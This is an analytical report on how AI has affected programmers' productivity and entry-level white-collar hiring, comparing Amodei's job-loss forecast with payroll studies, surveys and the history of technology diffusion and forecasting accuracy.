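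Faster coding alone can't explain an eightfold rise. Suppose coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and each new feature still needs as much code and as much other work as before. Even instant coding would then only double the number of features and the amount of code. So either AI sped up the other work too, or engineers are writing more code for each hour of other work.

There is some evidence that programmers use AI to write code that would not otherwise have been written. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of error in Anthropic's service, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but probably nobody would have made them by hand. Some of the extra code is less useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves, such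 as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another.

Kwa estimated how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. In his simplest model, he assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI doesn't help with anything else, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. Output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. He lowers this to about 2.5 to allow for AI helping more with unimportant code. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing, as the first METR trial gives some reason to suspect, the estimate falls to around 2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

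Even if each researcher produced 2.5 times as much, AI would not improve 2.5 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa notes that in April 2026 Anthropic described AI's effect on its overall pace of progress as "well short of" a doubling.

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported an even smaller effect in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but the laboratory saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. AI therefore completed few changes entirely on its own, though the figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did, since steering a change might take a minute or a day.

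Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was more enthusiastic the following month. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he didn't claim the process runs without people.

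His view is hard to reconcile with the October report, which attributed the unusually high score of the new model Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. AI could be a major factor without any acceleration if further progress is also getting harder. Google's release of another model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November may also have changed the situation. But the October finding is better evidence than an executive's judgement in an interview, because it rests on an index that the laboratory tracks over time.

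### What programmers say about time saved

Surveys can cover the whole job, including the parts that a trial leaves out. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers and academics. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast but 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about value. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks that would have taken them a long time but don't matter much.

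Respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. These estimates may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew that developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

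Atlassian, which makes project management software, found that the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68 percent to 26 percent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28 percent noticed much less friction in their work than before AI. Engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, so some of the time developers save may become extra work for their managers.

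AI tools are unlikely to have become less useful over that year. Different people may have answered, and someone who uses AI every day may forget how long the work used to take. METR's respondents may have reported growing gains because many of them were enthusiasts, as half regularly used Claude Code.

The need to check AI's work is clearer than the time it saves. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 80 percent of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Asked how far they trusted its output, 48 percent said they trusted it when they could easily verify it, which was the most common answer. Only 7 percent trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

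### Are there fewer jobs for programmers?

A speed-up of 1.37 would let 73 programmers do the work of 100. A company could employ 27 percent fewer programmers, or keep them all and make 37 percent more software. We can't tell from the formula which option the company will choose.

So far there is no clear sign that AI has caused large job cuts. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted coding agents. They rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in a firm's total workforce, but their estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent. Agents could therefore have eliminated one engineering job in ten without it showing up in the results.

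The study covers about 700,000 workers, which is only part of the profession. Because it compares firms with one another, it would also miss anything that reduced hiring at all of them, such as investors expecting every software company to manage with fewer people. And the total can stay steady while young developers lose jobs, if companies hire experienced developers instead.

Some programmers may be leaving employment to work for themselves. The share of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey who were freelance or self-employed rose from 3.9 percent to 10.5 percent in a year. The company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, links this to AI agents, which let one person direct the work of many. But the increase could also reflect who chose to answer the survey, or people who went freelance because they lost their jobs.

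### AI is starting to do the other tasks too

The main objection to all these modest figures is that they depend on people doing the review, testing and design, while AI is improving at those too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research and development, and that this progress is getting harder to measure. Demirer and colleagues also expect the bottlenecks they found to ease as AI improves.

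The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where an AI reviewer now reads every proposed code change. When the company ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer can catch some that people don't. But if a person still has to read every change to look for the rest, review takes about as long as before.

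Claude has also become better at problems where the engineer isn't sure what the solution looks like. Its success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude model graded the results. In one case, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken an engineer two or three days.

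The evidence that AI is good at deciding what to do next is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and had its models suggest what to do instead. A Claude model that was shown how each session ended then compared the AI's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51 percent of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked only moments when people had chosen badly, this doesn't show that AI has better judgement overall. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

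If AI could speed up all of these tasks as much as it has coding, s would approach 1 and the limit on the total speed-up would largely disappear. Programmers would then reach the third of Amodei's stages, where AI does 90 percent of their tasks from end to end. Google DeepMind's figures suggest that even a leading AI company was well short of that stage in October 2026, since only about 12 percent of its code changes needed no human steering or contribution.

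## Have entry-level office jobs been disappearing, and is AI the cause?

Amodei's jobs forecast runs until 28 May 2030, so it can't have failed yet, though its unemployment prediction is well off course. Its prediction about entry-level jobs has more support, because American employers have been hiring fewer young people in the occupations where AI can do the most. But the fall is much smaller than half, and economists disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

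### Unemployment so far

The forecast was that unemployment would reach 10 to 20 percent. In November 2026 the US rate was 4.0 percent, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell anyway because about 178,000 people left the labour force, meaning they neither had a job nor were looking for one.

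The labour force has shrunk by a million in a year, so the unemployment rate may make the job market look healthier than it is. The effect is small, though, because the labour force is about 170 million people. Counting the whole missing million as unemployed would raise the rate to about 4.6 percent.

Early in 2026, the unemployment rate was 5.6 percent for recent graduates and 4.2 percent for all workers, according to New York Federal Reserve figures reported by Zahn (2026) in *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* Four years earlier, the two rates were nearly identical. The graduates' rate had risen by 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

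Unemployment could still reach 10 percent by 2030. It rose from 5 to 10 percent in less than two years during the financial crisis of 2008. But a rise caused by another recession wouldn't show that Amodei was right about AI.

### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They first published it in August 2025 and updated it a year later. Their data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. The main sample includes only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

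The study compares occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of their work AI could do or already does. Its main measure comes from Eloundou and colleagues' *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), which used GPT-4 to rate how easily language models could automate each task on a US government list of what workers in each occupation do. A second measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, counts how often people use Claude for those tasks. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, with software development and customer service among the most exposed.

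| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed groups of occupations | down about 11 percent |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed groups | up about 10 percent |
| Aged 22 to 25, all occupations | down about 2 percent |
| Aged 35 to 40, all occupations | up about 11 percent |
| All ages, most exposed group | up about 4 percent |
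| All ages, all occupations | up about 6 percent |

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of other young workers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the study finds no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

Firms have mostly reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed group as in the least exposed one. Base pay changed little, though the payroll records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

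The losses depend on how people use AI. The Anthropic index separates automation, where Claude does a task for someone, from assistance, where it helps a person do the task. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation. Assistance showed no such link for these workers, but among workers aged 41 to 49, occupations with more of it had employment growth about 2.4 points higher.

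One explanation is that AI is good at knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate offers. An experienced worker also knows things that come only from practice, such as how to calm an angry client. The study finds faster growth for experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice, even after adjusting for education. Its evidence on taught knowledge is weaker because that pattern is no longer significant after the same adjustment.

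Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are describing patterns and have not estimated how much of the decline AI caused. They point out three problems:

- More and less exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.
- The gap shrinks when they adjust for education.
- The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

The disagreement with national surveys is much smaller in the sectors relevant to Amodei's forecast. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group in ADP's data, but by only 2 points in the government's American Community Survey. Most of the discrepancy comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, the relative fall was 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the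 survey. Those sectors include many of the jobs covered by Amodei's warning, which Axios reported was about technology, finance, law and consulting.

Government payroll data also support the general pattern. Tucker (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, finds similar differences by age and industry, along with fewer people entering entry-level roles. Tucker measures exposure to AI by industry, which is less precise than measuring it by occupation because a software company also employs cleaners and a hospital also employs programmers.

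### Why 19 percent, 11 percent and half are different measures

Suppose there were 100 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022. By June 2026 there were 89, a fall of 11 percent. If their number had grown by 10 percent, as the number of other young workers did, there would have been 110. The shortfall is 21 out of 110, or 19 percent.

Amodei's "half" is a share of the jobs that would exist without AI, so the 19 percent is the closer comparison. With 110 as the benchmark, his forecast would come true only if employers cut the present 89 workers to 55, a further drop of 38 percent, in less than four years.

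The shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. If it keeps growing by four points every eleven months, it will be about 36 percent in May 2030. That would be a very large loss for one age group, but the shortfall would have to grow almost twice as fast to reach 50 percent by then. That could happen if AI becomes much more capable or companies adopt it faster.

The 19 percent may also overstate the number of jobs lost. If someone who would have become a programmer takes a warehouse job instead, the exposed occupations lose a worker and the comparison group gains one, and both changes widen the gap. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample were in exposed occupations. If this kind of switching explained the whole gap, only about 5 of the 100 would have had to switch, and exposed occupations would have 9 percent fewer young workers than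 they otherwise would, not 19 percent.

If AI is the only cause, the true number is probably between these figures. Some of the missing workers found jobs less exposed to AI, but young people's total employment fell slightly while every older group's grew, so others probably found no job.

### Studies that find no rise in unemployment

If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, summer 2026 would have been a likely time to see it, because a new class was looking for jobs and employers were using more capable AI. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for such an effect among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey that produces the official unemployment rate.

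Unemployment among young graduates is usually nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so summer 2026 was compared with the four previous summers. The comparison showed no unusual jump, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including young graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching raised the rate by nearly two points, but summer 2026 still didn't stand out.

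These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduates' job prospects, but weaker evidence against a gradual decline. The survey includes few young graduates each month, so it could easily miss a real increase of a few tenths of a point. Comparing 2026 with earlier summers would also miss part of AI's effect if AI was already affecting graduates in those summers.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion in July. According to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he found that unemployment had not worsened more for workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than for workers in less exposed jobs. He also found that no occupation on the government's list has all its tasks done by Claude. He did not expect AI to have noticeably raised unemployment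 a year later.

But McCrory agreed that employers had been hiring fewer young people in highly exposed roles. His unemployment comparison may miss many of the people affected, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job can't appear in either group.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys about AI use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. It detected no change in earnings or hours from chatbot use among workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI. This is stronger evidence than comparing occupations by their expected exposure, because it relies on what workers and employers did. But the data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks, and a fall in hiring affects people who already have jobs the least.

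### How hiring can fall without unemployment rising

Suppose 150 of a company's 1,000 employees leave in a normal year, and it hires 150 people to replace them. If workers become nervous about changing jobs and only 100 leave, the company hires only 100. It still employs 1,000 people and has laid nobody off, but it has a third fewer openings for newcomers. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, and the ADP data show both rates falling since 2022.

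The newcomers don't necessarily become unemployed. The official unemployment rate counts only people who have no work and have generally looked for some in the past four weeks. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst but works in a café counts as employed. One who goes back to university or stops looking is outside the labour force. The Stanford study can therefore show a large loss of jobs exposed to AI even though Fairlie and Wu find no rise in unemployment.

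A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and a group called RAISE US describes the same pattern. The US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the missing jobs to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

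The 1.5 million missing jobs are 4.5 percent of the number expected and include jobs at every level. The report tracks entry-level work through job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026. That share was almost unchanged across the whole economy.

Some published figures are much larger, but they often start from an unusual year. The Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026) says that entry-level job advertisements in New York fell by roughly 37 percent between 2022 and 2024. Employers were hiring rapidly in 2022 as they recovered from the pandemic, so some of that fall would have happened without AI.

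Even losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs wouldn't necessarily raise unemployment to 10 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the 31.9 million white-collar jobs are entry-level. Half of those would be about 4 million. If everyone who lost or failed to get one became unemployed, and nothing else changed, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.0 to about 6.4 percent. In this example, it would reach 10 percent only if experienced workers lost jobs too, or if people without work spent less and caused a wider slump.

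### Other possible causes

The US began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make companies more reluctant to expand, and they still affect hiring. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) names elevated interest rates and inflation as reasons for the weak hiring that month. But higher rates don't easily explain why young people in occupations exposed to AI have done worse than other young people, since construction, for example, is highly sensitive to interest rates and has little exposure to AI.

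Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed. The data come from firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
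| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates changes the results almost not at all. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly captures industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt software companies and other office employers.

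Education makes the largest difference. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties, so employers may find recent graduates less prepared. BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished* also reports that Gad Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, thinks the country has had a growing oversupply of graduates. Either explanation would mean AI caused less of the gap.

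But adjusting for education can also hide AI's effect. If AI is best at what universities teach, it will hurt occupations full of graduates most, and comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates will remove part of that effect. The gap also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, which a shortage of well-prepared graduates can't explain. The table's figures of 9 and 18 points are therefore best read as a range. With all three adjustments, the uncertainty is wider still, from about −19 to +3 points.

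Remote work is an explanation with stronger support from other researchers. Managers find it harder to train a beginner who works from home, so they may prefer someone experienced. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the New York Fed found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work is common.

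The Stanford results contradict this in part. The gap remains after adjusting for remote work, and it appears even in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. But Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much of the link between AI exposure and hiring. The studies may disagree because they used different data, and nobody has settled which data set is better. Remote work and AI may also work together, because firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt AI later.

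A gap between younger and older workers in occupations with the same AI exposure doesn't rule out AI as the cause. Federal Reserve researchers found such a gap, according to the business newsletter The Daily Upside. Their finding shows that young workers' problems don't come only from choosing exposed occupations. But AI could affect a junior programmer more than a senior one, and the Stanford study finds that kind of difference.

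### Trends from before ChatGPT

The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, so something else must have started the decline. He suspects remote work. Higher interest rates are another possible cause, since rates rose in March 2022 and hiring began to fall around May.

Graduates had been losing their advantage for longer than that. In summer 2021 the employment rate of recent graduates was 12.1 percentage points higher than that of all workers, according to the think tank Employ America. The gap had shrunk by 0.6 points when ChatGPT appeared, and it shrank by another point over the following year. Few companies can have replaced many graduates with AI in 2023, so AI is unlikely to have caused most of this acceleration.

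The Stanford data also show a boom and bust. During the pandemic, exposed occupations did well because people could do much of the work from home. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, had risen 13 points from its 2018–2019 level. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the boom, and the rest took it about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

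The gap returned to its old level in late 2022 and kept widening for more than three years. If firms had only been correcting for overhiring, it should have stopped widening at that level. The pattern also remains when the researchers leave out technology companies and computer occupations, where the hiring boom was most visible.

Broader weakness in the job market explains part of young people's difficulty finding work. Unemployment has risen over three years for young people without degrees as well as for graduates, according to *Class of 2026* by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank. EPI takes this as a sign that AI isn't driving the weakness. That is a reasonable conclusion about youth unemployment in general, but it doesn't explain why employment fell among young people in occupations exposed to AI and rose among those in other occupations.

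AI has probably caused some of the gap since 2023. The gap has kept widening as AI has improved, affects the youngest workers most, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Young people's employment in the most exposed group also fell most in the states where people use Claude most, by about 19 percent, although those states differ in other ways. The education results suggest that AI could account for half of the gap or less, but none of the studies can measure its share precisely.

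### Employers acting in advance

A company can cut jobs because of AI before AI can do the work. In May 2025 Axios reported that Walmart was cutting 1,500 corporate jobs in anticipation of a shift to AI. It also reported that the security company CrowdStrike had cut 500 jobs, 5 percent of its workforce, while saying that AI was "reshaping every industry". Executives were privately discussing whether to pause new job advertisements until they knew whether AI could do the work. Axios itself required managers to explain why AI wouldn't do a job before it approved a new position.

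Employers' expectations about AI may help explain why firms have reduced hiring without speeding up layoffs. An employer recovers the cost of training a beginner only after a year or more. Levanon, quoted by BambooHR, says employers who expect AI to automate a job soon see no reason to hire and train a new graduate for it. An employer who expects the same AI to help experienced staff would keep them.

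Some employers may be using AI as an excuse for job cuts. Fairlie and Wu report that the technology investor Marc Andreessen called AI a convenient scapegoat and said that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were eliminating. He has an interest in defending AI, but his point is plausible, since investors may react better to a company that says it is adopting AI than to one that says it hired too many people.

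Whether employers start hiring again depends on why they stopped. An employer who stopped because AI does the work has little reason to resume. One who only expected AI to do the work may have to rehire if it disappoints, and one who used AI as an excuse will hire when business improves. The payroll data show the same drop in employment in all three cases.

### What Amodei has said since

Amodei has moved between severe and milder versions of his forecast. Lichtenberg reports that in his January 2026 essay, Amodei described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" that could leave a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. This went further than his May 2025 forecast because it concerned permanent harm to workers at many levels.

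He sounded more hopeful at an event in New York on 5 May 2026. If AI automates 90 percent of a job, he said, the remaining 10 percent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and each person produces about ten times as much. He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something when it can be used more efficiently. But he added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption", as Lichtenberg reports. His argument doesn't settle how many jobs would remain, because a company whose staff produce ten times as much may or may not find ten times as many customers.

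In June he warned about job losses again. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* says there is "a decent possibility" that AI will cause "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, possibly because the technology reproduces human thinking so broadly. The essay also predicts new economic opportunities and says Anthropic tries to help customers do more with their existing staff. It gives no new percentage of jobs or date, so it doesn't replace the 2025 forecast or show that he has withdrawn it.

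The older warning is still circulating. On 25 November 2026, Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, described it as a warning that AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Changing "half" to "some" makes the forecast almost certain to come true, because replacing only a few jobs would be enough.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he had expected AI to displace more workers by now than it has, according to Fairlie and Wu. Like Amodei, he had early knowledge of AI's capabilities, but he overestimated how quickly employers would respond. This doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which has more than three years left to run.

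### Anthropic's own scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic published an economic model that allows a rough check on Amodei's figures. *What will our economic future look like?* sets out three scenarios for the US in 2030 but gives no probabilities for them. The figures below come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | Share of the economy's tasks that use AI | Unemployment in 2030 | White-collar employment |
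|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4 percent | little affected | little affected |
| Substantial | 12 percent | 4.6 percent | down about 4 percent |
| Extreme | nearly a third | nearly 12 percent | down more than 20 percent |

Unemployment reaches Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent only in the extreme scenario, and even then it is near the bottom of the range. Anthropic says that scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and companies that adopt it quickly. White-collar employment as a whole would fall by much less than half, though the fall could be steeper for beginners.

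The substantial scenario illustrates why unemployment alone is not enough to judge AI's effects. In it, AI can do half of all office work by 2030, yet unemployment is only slightly higher than in November 2026. People still do most of that work without AI, and many who lose their jobs move to other occupations.

The model leaves out recessions, financial crises and government policy, any of which could matter more than the factors it includes. It also doesn't track individual workers. Some economists who reviewed it regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The scenarios show how much would have to change for Amodei's forecast to come true, but given these limits, they don't show that it is wrong.

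### Can a warning be right if the event never happens?

Amodei says he warned about job losses so that governments and companies could prevent or prepare for them, a defence Hinton did not have for his claim about reading scans. "The first step is warn," Amodei told Axios in May 2025. In June 2026 he wrote that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom". If people act on such a warning and the losses never come, the forecast was wrong but may have been useful.

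A warning can also be worth giving when the event is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear, and an early warning would help millions of people retrain. The jobs probably won't disappear, just as most people who buy fire insurance never have a fire. But whoever gives the warning should state the probability, and Amodei said "could" without giving one.

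The defence doesn't explain why unemployment was still low in 2026. That would require evidence that governments or employers had acted on the warning and saved enough jobs to affect the unemployment rate. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he feared policymakers' early steps were at least a year behind AI's progress. Anthropic's summary of its own proposals, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets out plans for unemployment of about 5 percent, 10 percent and unprecedented levels. These include wage insurance, expanded unemployment benefits and possibly a basic income. Anthropic also committed $350 million to research and a fellowship programme, but it did so in June 2026, too late to have prevented job losses in the previous year.

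Warnings about job losses can also cause some of the harm they are meant to prevent. An employer who hears that AI will soon do a graduate's work may stop hiring graduates, and a student who hears the same may avoid the field. Amodei can fairly reply that staying silent can also do harm, because workers can't prepare for a risk they don't know about. He could make his warnings less harmful by giving a probability and saying what he expects both if governments do nothing and if they adopt his proposals. His 2025 forecast did not separate those two cases, so low unemployment in 2030 would not show whether the warning had worked or he had overestimated the risk.

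## How fast do new technologies spread, and how well is that forecast?

Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear by May 2030 only if employers adopted AI quickly and reorganised their work around it. With earlier technologies, this usually took decades. Early adoption of AI has been unusually fast, but by spring 2026 Americans were using it for only about 6 percent of their working hours. Forecasters have been better at predicting which technologies will appear than when they will arrive or how they will change work.

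### The S-shaped curve

If you plot the share of people or firms that use a new technology against time, the line often looks like a stretched S. A few enthusiasts start, most people follow once the technology has proved itself and become cheaper, and the cautious come last. The economist Zvi Griliches described this pattern in 1957 among American farmers switching to hybrid corn, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo recount in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* The usual formula is:

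share = S / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here S is the level at which adoption stops growing, k is the speed, t is the date and m is the date at which adoption reaches half of S. Going from 10 to 90 percent of S takes about 4.4/k years, or about nine years when k is 0.5.

S is hard to estimate from early data. If use of a technology rises from 2 to 4 percent in a year, everyone might eventually use it, or use might level off at 20 percent. A year later, use would be at 7.8 percent in the first case and 7.2 percent in the second, a difference that would be hard to detect in a survey. Four years after that, use would be at 60 percent in the first case and 19 percent in the second.

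The curve also counts anyone who uses the technology at all. People can therefore be counted long before they rely on it for much of their work. Firms often take even longer to change jobs, buildings and procedures to suit it.

### Electric factories

The best-known example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David used to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1990s. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations for electric lighting in 1881. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors supplied well under half a percent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). The share was about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and passed 50 percent only in the 1920s.

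A forecaster in 1904 could have fitted an S-curve to the last two figures, assuming that every factory would eventually switch. That curve would have reached 50 percent in 1916, at least four years too early.

At first, many owners simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same overhead shafts and belts. The bigger change was to give each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and build lighter, single-storey factories. Devine (1983) argues in *From Shafts to Wires* that electricity's main benefit was greater output from the same labour and capital, rather than energy savings. David found that the spread of these separate motors was closely associated with a surge in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929, about four decades after the first power stations.

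Some economists objected that comparing computing with electricity was useless because computing had become cheaper much faster. David replied that the pace depends mainly on how hard it is to change everything around the new technology, such as buildings, skills and the organisation of work. He used "technological presbyopia" (long-sightedness) to mean seeing a technology's distant future clearly while missing the obstacles just ahead. The term fairly describes Hinton on image analysis and Amodei on code.

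### How long technologies take to reach a country

Electrification was not unusually slow. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 major technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average. In an earlier version, they put the average at 47 years and the median at 35 (Comin and Hobijn, 2008). The lag was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

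Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries, and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |

These estimates measure when each country began using a technology, so they leave out the years it then took to reach most people. They also include many poor countries, and rich ones usually adopt earlier. For AI, the result would depend on whether we counted from ChatGPT in 2022 or from the first neural networks decades before. The figures are a reason to expect AI to reach most countries quickly, but they can't be used to predict how soon it will change work there.

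### How often technology forecasts come true

Several researchers have gone back to old forecasts and counted the successes. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of experts judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" means 90 percent and 45 of the 100 came true, the average Brier score is 0.45 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for giving every item a 50 percent chance.

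Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at forecasts that gave a year for an event. They counted a forecast as successful if it missed by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A ten-year forecast could therefore be up to three years early or late and still count as successful.

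*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 forecasts for 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast scored 1 if the predicted system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in at least one technologically developed country.

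| Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, made in 1967 for 2000 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50 percent |
| Forecasts with a year, up to 10 years ahead | The event came within 30 percent of the horizon | 38 to 39 percent |
| Forecasts with a year, 11 or more years ahead | The same | 14 percent |
| 81 military technologies, made in the 1990s for 2020 | The system existed somewhere, with part marks | Average score of 0.76 |

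Much of the difference between 14 percent and 0.76 probably comes from how the two studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a miss if the technology arrived ten years early, while Kott and Perconti counted it as a success, even if hardly anyone used the technology. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption because armies may not buy a weapon until a war makes it necessary. Their result shows that people can often predict whether something will exist in 25 years, which is much easier than predicting the year it will arrive.

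Forecasts that named a year missed more often at long range, even though the rule allowed them a larger error. But about six in ten forecasts looking ten years ahead or less also missed. According to the abstract of Fye's paper, events were as likely to come sooner than forecast as later.

By the same rule, Amodei's six-month limit for AI writing 90 percent of code would extend only to early November 2025, and his forecast would still be wrong even for Anthropic's own merged code. Hinton's ten-year date would extend to October 2029, which leaves time for AI to do better than radiologists on a general hospital's scans.

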